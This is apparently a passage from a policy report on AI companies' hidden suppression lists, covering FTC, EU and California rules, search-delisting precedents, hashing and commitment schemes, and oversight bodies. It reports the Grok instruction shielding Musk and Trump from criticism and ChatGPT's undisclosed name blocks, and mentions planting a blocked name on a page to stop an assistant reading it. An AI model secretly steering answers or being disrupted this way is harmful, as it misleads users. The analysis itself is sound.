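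The FTC argues that the new law has much the same problem, because AI companies could still be liable when a customer uses their product in a discriminatory way. A company might alter accurate answers to reduce that risk. The FTC would consider it deceptive to do so secretly, even if the company was trying to obey state law. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception.

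Sayyed responds persuasively that, by the FTC's own account, adequate disclosure prevents deception. A company could therefore obey both laws by adjusting its system to comply with Colorado's law and telling users that it had done so. The ACLU adds that the FTC has no evidence that consumers expect AI to ignore anti-discrimination laws, and that states can regulate discrimination in hiring or housing whatever software a company uses.

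The same reasoning would apply to a state law that required entries on a suppression list. If a state barred AI companies from revealing sealed convictions, a company could comply and tell users that it leaves out some court records. The FTC would have grounds to object only if the company pretended its record was complete.

Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the statement, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as proposed a month later, with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even if it does, the statement would create no new legal duties. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court that its theory was right.

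### A judge of truth

Groups that often disagree about regulation told the FTC to withdraw or narrow its "ideological bias" proposal. Zac Morgan, a lawyer quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), warned against turning the agency into the "Federal Truth Commission".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, made a similar objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint comment with those two groups. The groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. A newspaper that promised to report the truth but had an undisclosed slant would have to change its editing or print a warning, and a federal agency would decide whether the warning was good enough. They also point out that a later administration could use the same power against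 AI answers about climate science or vaccines.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC about state laws. Its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws across the country and calls for Congress to set a national standard. But the institute opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC, and argues that the agency should leave companies' content policies alone and deal with state laws that restrict interstate commerce.

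Mike Masnick is much more suspicious of the FTC's motives. In Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), he predicts that the agency will punish answers that Trump's supporters dislike. The proposal gives him some reason to think so, since its examples of bad steering include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices" but no comparable example from the political right. Sayyed, who supports parts of the proposal, makes the same criticism. He notes that the FTC exempts some safety refusals without explaining why consumers would expect those and not other undisclosed limits.

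Keith Fentonmiller doubts that disclosure would protect companies. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), he describes Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes its Catholic outlook but also promises to tell the truth. Users might not know how to reconcile the two, so the FTC could decide that the disclosure had failed. Fentonmiller adds that in 2004 the agency's chairman refused to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

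The Commission argues that a company may build a biased assistant but may not sell it as unbiased. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already made a similar argument about Apple News. According to Reason (2026), Ferguson acknowledged Apple's right to choose what it publishes but denied that the First Amendment protects "material misrepresentations made to consumers". This is a sound principle, and the FTC has used it against AI companies before, including DoNotPay, which claimed that its "robot lawyer" was comparable to a human one.

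The misrepresentation is hard to prove. A court can test whether a chatbot performs as well as a lawyer, but many questions have no single best answer. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr. ChatGPT's third choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. To show that either answer was a distortion, the FTC would have to decide how influential Einstein and Ford were.

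A suppression list avoids much of this problem. If a company had put King on such a list, the FTC could confirm this from the company's records without ranking any Americans. Sayyed proposes limiting the policy to claims of this kind, such as claims about whether a system followed a stated constraint, used identified sources or avoided specified data. That version would be much less useful against ideological bias, but it would work better for hidden entries than the FTC's draft.

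The narrower approach has some precedent. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) describes a 1967 case in which the FTC challenged advertisements for a health encyclopedia. The advertisements promised that readers could prevent most diseases, and the FTC could test that promise without treating the book's contents as the offence. Szóka and colleagues think the current proposal goes well beyond such cases, because the FTC can't enforce a general promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective.

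### What the government can make a company say

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The main exception for businesses comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The government usually needs a much stronger justification to require anything more.

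A law can fail this test even if it only requires companies to explain their own policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The ACLU cites the case to show that courts have repeatedly rejected laws that make platforms "convey the company's policy views on intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

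How a legislature words a disclosure requirement could therefore decide whether it survives. A law that made OpenAI tell users "a filter stopped this answer", or report how many names the filter contained, would require it to disclose facts. But a law that made it say whether each entry "suppressed political criticism" would require it to take a position on a disputed question. The FTC's proposal has this weakness because it could lead a company to describe its design choices as ideological.

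EFF and the other joint commenters think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a legal challenge. The text already exists, so a company wouldn't have to write anything or profess a belief. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. The same reasoning could apply to a suppression list, which also already exists and is a record of fact.

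But a court might also treat the choice of entries as editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social networks engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. It did not decide whether an AI company does the same when it shapes a model's answers, and one justice raised AI as an open question. The case also involved a Texas law that required platforms to explain individual removals. The Court told the lower courts to consider whether this requirement burdened expression too much.

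A duty to give an automatic notice would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish the whole list. The notice costs little to add once the filter exists, and it concerns an answer that the user asked for. But the law is unsettled, and a company with a strong interest in secrecy could try several arguments. Companies can still publish their lists voluntarily, and the First Amendment doesn't restrict European lawmakers.

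### Rules for federal purchases

The US government has more freedom to set rules for AI companies when it is their customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. One is that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

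Vendors can meet the transparency part of this rule by disclosing documents such as a system prompt, a specification or test results. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to request basic documents, such as a use policy and a model card (a short description of a model and its limits), and to make sure their staff can report outputs that break the rules. The joint commenters oppose the FTC's proposal but accept that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases.

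These rules could apply to a hidden list of political topics or sources. A federal employee who used Grok while it had the instruction about Musk and Trump would have a good argument that xAI had encoded a partisan judgment. The case is weaker for the six ChatGPT names, because a block that follows a privacy complaint isn't obviously ideological, even if the person is a political commentator like Turley. The disclosure goes to the agency buying the product, and the order gives the public no right to see it.

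### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 53, they must "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model" and give it to regulators on request. The documentation includes how they filtered the training data. They must also help businesses that build on the model understand its "capabilities and limitations".

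A suppression list that the company applied during training could therefore appear in these documents, at least in general terms. If a developer removed every article from a certain newspaper, a regulator could ask how the developer selected its data. But an output filter belongs to the finished product, not the model, so OpenAI could fully document the model and leave out the filter that blocked the name "David Mayer".

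The public gets much less information. Companies must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers the main websites they collected text from and, in general terms, how they removed illegal material. They don't have to reveal the details of that removal. A publisher might work out that its site was missing from the list of main sources, but it could not tell whether the company had blocked the site or simply collected little from it.

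The voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its transparency chapter commit to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation" on a standard form. Its safety chapter, for the most advanced models, focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A secret list that kept an opposition party out of answers before an election might count as manipulation in an extreme case, but the chapter does not specifically require companies to disclose one.

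Another part of the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't require companies to tell them when the system has withheld something. The EU's Digital Services Act may do more for ChatGPT's users, depending on how much of the product it covers.

### California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Blocking a name falls far below that threshold.

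SB 53 also requires a shorter report when a developer releases a new model. Among other things, the report must describe any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. That would cover a published ban on using the model to make weapons, but probably not a name filter, which restricts what the assistant tells people rather than what they may do with it.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must state whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A company that deleted all pages containing certain words should have to mention the cleaning, but it could give the purpose as "improving quality" and leave out the words. The law would not have revealed the names ChatGPT couldn't say, since OpenAI seems to have blocked them after training.

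Congress is also focusing on dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

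Evaluators with that much access could come across a suppression list, but their job would be to look for dangerous capabilities. Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that a company would have to tell the regulator or users which people, topics or sources it blocks. The proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still require companies to give notice of such blocks if its law survived a First Amendment challenge.

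### Which rules reach a list

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must disclose | To whom | Is a suppression list covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specifications and published prompts | Voluntary | Companies that choose to | Public | Only if it is in the published text |
| FTC policy statement | Apparently still proposed | Companies that market AI systems | Users | Possibly, but a general warning might be enough |
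| Colorado's revised AI law | Takes effect January 2027 | Companies involved in automated decisions | People affected | No |
| Federal purchasing rules | In force | Vendors of language models | Federal agencies | Only if it reflects an ideological judgment |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Makers of general-purpose models | Mostly regulators and business customers | Partly, if it affects training |
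| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of the most powerful models | Mostly the public | No |
| California AB 2013 | In force | Developers of generative AI | Public | Only as a general account of data cleaning |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Developers of advanced models | Mainly a new federal regulator | Apparently not |

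## The risks of publishing a list, and forms of partial disclosure

No current disclosure rule clearly requires a company to publish its whole suppression list, and publishing some entries would do harm. Suppose the shop assistant who stole a coat 20 years ago persuades a company to keep the theft out of its AI assistant's answers. If the company then published her name and the reason for the entry, it would reveal the theft it had agreed to withhold. Entries for topics or newspapers seldom have this problem. Similar lists from search engines and internet regulators have already leaked or been published deliberately, so there is some evidence about the effects of making a list public.

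### Lumen and the Spanish fine

Lumen is a public database of requests to remove material from the internet. Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 after a conversation with Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard professor whose name ChatGPT later blocked. It has collected about 35 million requests, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*. Companies choose whether to contribute, and Google sends the most. Google shares requests whether or not it grants them, so a notice in the database doesn't prove that Google removed anything.

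In May 2022 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Google €10 million over this arrangement, half for sending people's data to Lumen without a legal basis and half for obstructing their right to erasure. AEPD (2022) found that Google had passed on requesters' identities, email addresses and reasons, along with the address of the page each person wanted removed. Google's forms gave people no way to object to this transfer. Someone trying to hide a page could therefore end up in a second public database that pointed to it.

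Google argued that it and Lumen had a legitimate interest in transparency and in preventing fraud. The AEPD answered that they could pursue those aims without the requesters' personal data, according to Clifford Chance's *Spanish data protection agency imposes 10 million euro fine on Google* (2022). The AEPD told Google to delete the data it had shared from erasure requests and to urge Lumen to do the same. Linklaters noted that Google could appeal to Spain's High Court, but it is unclear whether Google did.

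The AEPD's answer works better for the general public than for researchers. Lumen says that copyright notices without the complainant's identity and the location of the material are "meaningless from a public transparency or research perspective". If a businessman sent 50 requests to remove 50 critical articles, a researcher who saw the requests without his name could not easily connect them.

### Telling publishers

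Sweden's regulator objected to a much smaller disclosure. When Google delisted a page, it notified the website's owner, giving the page's address but not the requester's name (*Google Spain v. Gonzáles*, 2025). The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) found that the notices still revealed who had made the request, which is plausible when an article is about one person. The owner could then republish the page at a new address, and it would reappear in searches for that person's name.

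The authority, then called Datainspektionen, fined Google 75 million kronor (about €7 million), partly over these notices and partly for failing to delist two results properly. It also told Google to stop notifying site owners unless the requester wanted it to.

Google said the notices helped publishers challenge mistakes and fraudulent requests. *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* (Edvardsen) reports that a Stockholm court found this hard to understand, because Google sent the notices only after removing the result. The court's reasoning is weak, since Google can reverse a removal. Google told European regulators that it had reinstated some results because of information from site owners (Fortune, 2014). The court had a stronger argument about harm, because in many cases a notice could undo the protection Google had just granted. Up to 5,690 people may have been affected.

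An appeal court later set the fine at 50 million kronor, according to Lexology's *Swedish court upholds Google fine*. Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC* records that Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal. Google now tells publishers only that it has removed a URL, and reportedly does so worldwide (JMW Solicitors' *Google’s Scandi-lous New Approach*). This protects people who request removals but leaves publishers with almost nothing to challenge.

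An AI company would face the same choice when it excluded a source. If it told a newspaper that its assistant no longer uses one report about a theft, the newspaper could often tell who had complained. A notice that the assistant no longer uses any of the newspaper's articles would reveal much less about any individual, and the newspaper would have more reason to care about the exclusion.

### Working out who asked

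A list can identify people even if it leaves out their names. Xue, Magno and colleagues studied 283 news articles that Google had delisted in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016). The BBC, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian had published links to the articles after receiving Google's notices. Using only public information, the researchers identified 80 people who had requested the delisting of 103 of the articles (36%). They thought the requester in most of the remaining cases was probably someone the article didn't name.

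The researchers then looked for delistings that nobody had made public. Among 4,164 articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*, they found two, along with the names of the apparent requesters. They estimated that this approach could uncover 30% to 40% of delisted news links across the EU.

The British result is good evidence that publishing the address of a delisted page can expose the requester. The Europe-wide estimate is much less reliable because it depends on the assumption that other countries' newspapers resemble those 283 British articles. Two finds in Spain are too few to confirm it, especially since the researchers had narrowed the search to likely cases. They also expected social networks, which account for far more delisting requests than news sites do, to be much harder to search.

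Exposure could seriously harm the people concerned. Many of the articles were about crimes such as sexual assault and murder. Xue and colleagues thought Google had probably delisted many of them because a conviction was spent or a court had cleared the requester. They kept the names to themselves and told Google what they had found.

Google also released some request data by accident. In 2015 the Guardian found figures on nearly 220,000 delisting requests in the source code of archived copies of Google's transparency report. CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows* reports that Google confirmed the data was authentic but said it came from a test it had stopped because the results weren't reliable enough to publish. The figures newspapers reported were totals by type of request and named nobody. A similar mistake with a file of names could have exposed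 thousands of people, so an AI company has good reason to keep its list separate from the system that produces its public statistics.

### New attention and sabotage

Publicity about a removal can revive the story someone wanted forgotten. Fortune described how Google had delisted a 2002 article about an FTC case from searches for a person's name. The delisting led to a new article about the old events, and the requester would have had to ask Google to delist that one too.

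This seems to be the exception. For the people they had identified, Xue and colleagues compared public interest in the two months before and after the British news sites republished the links. Google had enough search data for only 22 of the 80, and searches rose for 10 of them and fell for 12. Mentions on Twitter rose for 20 people and fell for 24. One person's mentions rose about 31-fold, although large swings can happen by chance when a person was rarely mentioned before. The news sites published links without saying who had made the requests, and publishing the names could attract much more attention.

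Publishing a list of blocked names would also make it slightly easier to disrupt an assistant that stops responding whenever one appears. Ars Technica pointed out that someone could add a blocked name to a web page to prevent ChatGPT from reading it. A company might do this to its own page of customer complaints. Even a long list would add little to this risk, because a saboteur needs only one name that works, and users found six without seeing any list.

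### Australia's leaked blocklist

A list of harmful websites can serve as a directory for people who want to visit them. In March 2009 the whistleblowing site WikiLeaks published about 2,400 web addresses and said they were the secret blacklist of ACMA, Australia's communications regulator. At the time, the government was proposing to make every internet provider block the sites on the regulator's list.

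ACMA denied that the leaked list was its own. It said its list had contained only about 1,000 addresses on the same date, but admitted that some sites were on both (Gelineau, 2009, *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*). The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia opposed the filter but agreed that WikiLeaks probably didn't have an exact copy. The group's *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* suggested that the document combined the official list with additions from a filter company or from older versions.

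Much of the list was as bad as the government had said. According to Graham Cluley's *Has Australian list of banned websites been leaked?*, the security company Sophos found that most of the sites were inappropriate or illegal and that many involved child abuse. Sophos urged people not to download the list. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used it to find such material, but the risk is obvious enough to justify keeping those addresses secret. In 2014, a readable copy of a German list of websites considered harmful to young people also appeared online.

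Publishing a topic is much less risky than publishing an address. Someone looking for bomb-making instructions learns almost nothing from reading that an assistant won't provide them. Knowing the exact words that trigger a filter is more useful, because the person can avoid them. So a company can publish the rule and keep the trigger words secret. The argument for secrecy is weaker for a simple name filter, since anyone who knows that a name is blocked can try misspelling it.

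### What secrecy had hidden

The Australian leak also revealed mistakes. The list included a dentist's office, a kennel and a consultancy for school canteens. Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked* also names two bus companies, several Wikipedia entries and the gambling company Betfair. Hackers had attacked the dentist's website more than a year earlier and briefly redirected its visitors to an adult site. The practice fixed the problem, but its manager told Gelineau that she learned about the listing only when a newspaper reporter called. ACMA confirmed the site was on its official blacklist but gave her no explanation.

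ACMA told the owner of the canteen consultancy that her site wasn't on its list, but she didn't know whether to believe this because the list was secret. A small newspaper would have the same reason to doubt an AI company that truthfully said it hadn't blocked the newspaper's site. Secrecy also fed the rumours about "David Mayer".

Requesters can also abuse secret lists. Harvard Law School describes how the law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen to study about 700 court orders sent to Google over four years. Nearly 200 were highly suspicious, and he confirmed that 80 were forgeries. In 2020 The Wall Street Journal found hundreds of cases in which people had copied an article they disliked, published the copy elsewhere with an earlier date, and claimed that the original infringed their copyright. Google restored 52,000 links after seeing the findings. Harvard runs Lumen and has an interest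 in praising it, but Google's decision to restore the links is strong evidence that the abuse was real.

Government demands can stay hidden in the same way. In 2021 the journalist Aroon Deep used the Lumen database to show that India's government had asked for the removal of hundreds of tweets criticising its handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. If a ministry asked an AI company to keep the same criticism out of its assistant's answers, no equivalent database would record the request.

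Secrecy can also mislead people about a system that is working fairly well. Google had illustrated the dangers of delisting with requests from former politicians and violent criminals. *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google* (Davidson, 2015) reported that figures in Google's source code suggested over 95% of requests came from ordinary people. Google had granted nearly half of the requests about private information and less than a quarter of those about political and public figures. Publishing these totals earlier would have improved the debate without exposing anyone.

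These examples are a strong argument against complete secrecy, but most of them don't justify publishing everything. The dentist needed a letter from the regulator, not a public list of child abuse sites. Volokh needed to read the court orders, but the public didn't need every requester's email address. The Indian demands are an exception because citizens should be able to judge what their government tries to suppress.

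### Lumen's compromise

Lumen now shows different people different amounts of detail. It tries to remove email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers from every notice. Google also withholds the names of people who complain about defamation, even when a name is part of a web address. For defamation complaints from the EU, it usually withholds the complainant's explanation as well. When Google can't share a request at all, it sometimes links to a placeholder that gives only the type of request.

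Lumen limits access to the rest. Lumen's *Researchers* explains that a member of the public can view one full notice per email address every 24 hours, while approved researchers can search much more of the database. For websites likely to host material such as intimate images published without consent, Lumen may show the full web addresses only to researchers affiliated with the project.

Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* reports that Lumen introduced the email requirement partly because of the directory problem, after concerns that people were using its copyright notices to find pirated material. The article also relays criticism that these limits hinder legitimate research. They slow down a quick check, but a journalist investigating one suspicious request can still read it, while no outsider can read an AI company's list.

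Lumen depends on companies choosing to send it notices. It lists Reddit, Twitter and YouTube as not currently doing so, and GitHub has paused while it reviews the privacy implications. An AI company could likewise stop contributing to a voluntary database when its entries became embarrassing.

### Categories, counts and delays

The safest thing to publish is a description of the kinds of entries on a list, such as false accusations, home addresses and court orders. Users can then learn what may be missing, but a company could describe an entry that protects its chief executive from criticism as a "reputation" entry, and nobody outside the company would know.

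Publishing counts can provide useful information without naming anyone. Thomas and colleagues, for example, found that just 1,000 requesters had made 16% of Google's delisting requests. Google also publishes anonymised examples of requests, but examples need more care, because "an Australian mayor whom our assistant falsely accused of bribery" identifies Brian Hood as clearly as his name does.

Small counts can identify people too, so statistical agencies often withhold them. Suppose an AI company replaces every number below ten in its annual report:

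| Reason for entry | True number | Published number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Private contact details | 64 | 64 |
| False statement about a person | 41 | 41 |
| Court order | 12 | 12 |
| Request from the company's own executives | 3 | Fewer than 10 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

The rule fails here because a reader can subtract 64, 41 and 12 from 120 to get the withheld number, 3. The company would have to withhold another number or round the total. Frequent updates cause a similar problem. If the total rises by one in the week after a politician threatens to sue, people will guess why, so a report every six months is safer than a weekly one.

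Withholding small numbers can also hide the entries that matter most. Grok's instruction about sources protected only two men, Elon Musk and Donald Trump. In the table, outsiders most need to know about the three requests from executives. A company should therefore withhold small numbers only for private requesters, and always publish exact counts for governments and its own staff. If OpenAI had reported even "fewer than ten" blocked names in 2024, users would have known that a list existed.

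Delayed release suits some topics and sources. A company that discovers a new way of getting dangerous instructions out of its assistant could reasonably wait a few weeks before describing the block it added, while it fixes the weakness properly. Delay works badly for elections, because voters need to know about a restriction before they vote. It works even worse for private people. The shop assistant's claim to privacy gets stronger as the theft gets older, so publishing her entry after ten years would expose her when that claim is strongest.

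### Why hashing names fails

A company could hash the names on its list, as GitHub did with Copilot's blocked words, and publish only the resulting codes. People could then hash their own names and look for a match. But they could do the same with other people's names, so anyone who hashed many likely names could find out which ones were on the list without having to turn a code back into a name.

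Suppose someone has a file of ten million candidate names and a computer that can hash a million of them per second:

10,000,000 names ÷ 1,000,000 names per second = 10 seconds

After ten seconds, that person would know every entry whose name was in the file. Hashing also failed to protect Copilot's blocked words and the German blocklist, which the authorities had distributed in hashed form.

A company can slow this down by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each name before hashing it, and publishing the salts so that people can still check their names. An attacker then has to test all ten million candidates separately against each entry. For a list of 1,000 people, that takes 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

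The company can also use a hash function that is slow by design. If each attempt takes a second, testing ten million names against one entry takes about 116 days on one computer, or under three hours on 1,000 computers. But even with salts and a one-second hash, an employer who wants to check a single job applicant can test that name against all 1,000 entries in about 17 minutes.

Adding a key that the company keeps secret stops outsiders from guessing the names on the list. But it also stops people from checking whether their own names are on it, so they learn nothing from the published codes.

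### Committing to a list

Secret codes become useful if an auditor can open them later. In a cryptographic commitment, the company combines its whole list with one long random number, hashes the result and publishes only the code:

*C* = *H*(*r*, *L*)

Here *L* is the list, *r* is the random number, *H* is the hash function and *C* is the published code. Outsiders can't test guesses about the list without also guessing *r*. If *r* has 128 binary digits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take around 10²⁵ years. With a good hash function, the company also has no practical way to find a different list that produces the same code.

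An auditor who later receives *L* and *r* can hash them and compare the result with *C*. A match shows that this is the list the company committed to on that date. If OpenAI had published a new commitment every day in November 2024, an auditor could have learned whether "David Mayer" was on its declared list before Reddit users noticed the block, and on which day OpenAI added or removed the name. That would have helped test OpenAI's statement that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. A company can also structure the commitment so that it can prove to one person that their name is on the list without revealing anyone else's.

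However, a commitment can't prove that there is no second list. Suppose a company commits to list A, with 100 names, while its filter also checks list B, with six more. The code depends only on list A and the random number, so the auditor's calculation will match whether or not list B exists. The company also might not use list A, or it might have removed other people from the model's training data. To find out, the auditor would have to inspect the software and its records.

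Commitments still make a second list riskier for the company. If a user comes across a blocked name that isn't on the committed list, the company can't add it later and claim it was always there.

### What to publish for each kind of entry

| Entry | How much to publish | What only auditors should see |
|---|---|---|
| Topic avoided by choice, such as elections | In full, with dates and reasons | Nothing |
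| News site or other lawful source | In full, after telling the owner | The identity of any private complainant |
| Government demand or court order | In part: who asked, on what legal ground and about what | Private people's details, and anything a court has sealed |
| Dangerous topic, such as bomb-making | In part: the general rule | Exact trigger words |
| Site with child abuse material | In part: the rule and a count | Addresses |
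| Private person | Only counts by category | Name, reason and evidence |

Lawful sources are good candidates for full publication because organisations have weaker privacy claims than people. Google says companies usually can't use data protection law to have results for their names delisted. A source's owner should hear before the public does, because a notice that a dentist's site is unsafe could drive patients away even if the block is a mistake. A personal blog needs more caution if its address or the reason for the block reveals something private about its author.

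For government demands, AI companies could copy Meta, which sends Lumen some of the orders it receives. Meta's stated policy is to publish each order with a summary of what it did in response, after removing private details and anything that could put someone in danger.

Public figures belong in more than one row. A politician's home address should stay secret, but the public should know about an entry that limits what an assistant says about the politician's work, even if the politician objects. The Grok instruction is an easy case for disclosure because it restricted criticism of two of the most powerful men in the world. A company can also publish an entry when the requester agrees, as the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. did. Without agreement, a company in Europe would need a legal basis for naming someone who had made a privacy request, and after the Spanish and Swedish decisions, the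 company would be unwise to assume that transparency is enough.

Confidential inspection also needs a legal basis, because the AEPD objected to Google's transfer of the data as well as to its publication. An AI company should therefore tell people, before they submit a request, that an auditor may read it. The company should give the auditor only what the check requires, which will usually include the name and the reason but not the person's email address.

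## Who could check the lists

An auditor who reads a suppression list in confidence is one of several possible checks. The table lists them, starting with the user who gets a blocked answer and ending with the courts.

| Checker | What they would need to see | What they could order |
|---|---|---|
| User | A notice that something is missing, and why | Nothing, though they can complain |
| Person or publisher named | Their own entry and the reason for it | A review, if the company offers one or the law requires it |
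| Internal reviewer | Every entry, the requester and the evidence | Removal or narrowing, unless a superior overrules them |
| Employee who reports wrongdoing | The entries or filters they work on | Nothing |
| Vetted researcher | The list, the filter's logs and the product that people use | Nothing, though they can publish findings |
| Independent board | The disputed entry, and similar ones for comparison | Whatever the company has agreed to accept |
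| Regulator | Records and software | Changes and fines, within its own law |
| Court | Evidence from both sides | Almost anything the law allows, including new entries |

### The user and the person named

A user who received a clear notice could report that ChatGPT had blocked the wrong David Mayer. But one user can't tell whether a block is a rare mistake or part of a pattern. Ross (2026), in *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, suggests that companies find ways to show researchers the notices they send, so the researchers could look for patterns.

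The person named has the strongest reason to object and often knows whether an accusation is true, but has difficulty finding out about the entry and getting an explanation. Jonathan Zittrain learned more than most. His December 2024 Atlantic essay, *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks*, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), recounts what OpenAI told him. The company had apparently spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023 and blocked his because of the false statements it saw about him. So OpenAI added at least one of the six names without a request. It also said that it blocked only a "tiny number" of names, because of privacy requests or persistent false statements.

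Zittrain had advantages most people lack. He had met OpenAI staff at academic workshops, and the company supports a data project at the Harvard library he directs. Ted Rall asked about his own name and got no reply. Zittrain's essay also shows why entries need a review date. OpenAI built the filter in early 2023 and had barely changed it by the end of 2024, so it still blocked his name because of errors that newer models might not have made.

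### Checks inside the company

An internal reviewer can correct a bad entry before it affects anyone. The Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies work with human rights groups, investors and academics, already expects similar internal oversight of government demands. Its *Implementation Guidelines* require a sufficiently senior manager to approve the procedures for handling these demands, and require the company to keep a record of each one.

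Senior approval would probably have stopped the Grok instruction if, as xAI said, an employee added it without asking anyone. It would not help if the senior manager wanted the entry. Under a better rule, nobody who benefits from an entry could approve it, and the reviewer could take a dispute to the board of directors. Even then, the company pays the reviewer and can replace them.

The GNI guidelines also call for a secure channel through which employees can report violations without fear of punishment. Such reports could expose a second, undeclared list, which a cryptographic commitment can't reveal. But few employees may know about such a list. A report that goes only to the executives responsible for it is also unlikely to achieve much, so employees need someone outside the company to tell. For entries about private people, a regulator or an independent board is safer than a newspaper.

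### Researchers and independent boards

Confidential access to the lists makes a researcher's job far easier. A researcher can read a short list in a minute, whereas detecting it without access could take hundreds of thousands of random attempts. If 5% of the entries on a long list are unjustified, a random sample of 60 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Random samples often miss rare entries, though. If a list has 10,000 entries and the company's executives requested three of them, a sample of 60 has only about a 2% chance of including any of those. Researchers should read every entry that came from a government or from the company itself, and sample the rest. They also need logs from the product people use, because the company could give them an incomplete list. Access is of little use without people to do the work. Ross reports that civil society groups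 lack enough money and staff to digest the transparency material companies already publish.

An independent board could decide individual appeals. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about particular posts, but Meta only has to respond to the board's wider recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). A response can be a refusal, as when Meta declined to say how many people and groups were on its dangerous organisations list. A board with similar powers over an AI company could take a wrongly blocked name off the list, but it could not make the company publish the list or even its length. The company would probably pay for the board and decide which disputes it could hear.

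### Regulators and courts

A regulator can demand records that a company would not volunteer. Canada's privacy regulators got OpenAI to describe its blocklist, which people had not managed to do in years of typing in names, but the investigation took three years. Regulators also tend to look only at what their own law covers, so a privacy authority might examine the entry for a private person and have no reason to ask about a blocked newspaper.

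Political misuse is a greater danger. Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* reports that Irene Khan, the UN's expert on free expression, warned that state and corporate interests are merging. A regulator is a weak check on a list entry that suits both the company and the government, such as one that protects a president who is friendly with the company's owner.

Companies have to obey courts, which hear both sides and usually give public reasons. But somebody has to know about an entry and pay to challenge it. Brian Hood dropped his case largely because of the cost, and NT1 waited almost four years for a decision on his Google links. Courts can also cause the problem, as with the Turkish orders against Grok.

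### What the main proposals ask for

The Oversight Board's July 2026 report on political criticism makes these recommendations to AI companies:

- Disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to everyday use.
- Publish a policy for answering demands that conflict with international human rights law.
- Give users a clear and specific notice when a legal restriction affects an answer, naming the restriction and the jurisdiction.
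- Look for restrictions that models have learned by accident, and correct them.
- Explain their approach to safety and risk to the businesses and governments that build on their models.

The Board's main reason is that many products depend on the same few models, and a business customer may find it hard to undo a restriction built into one. It also has some evidence that specific notices are practical. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it removed their post because of a government request, and it published evidence that the notices reached them.

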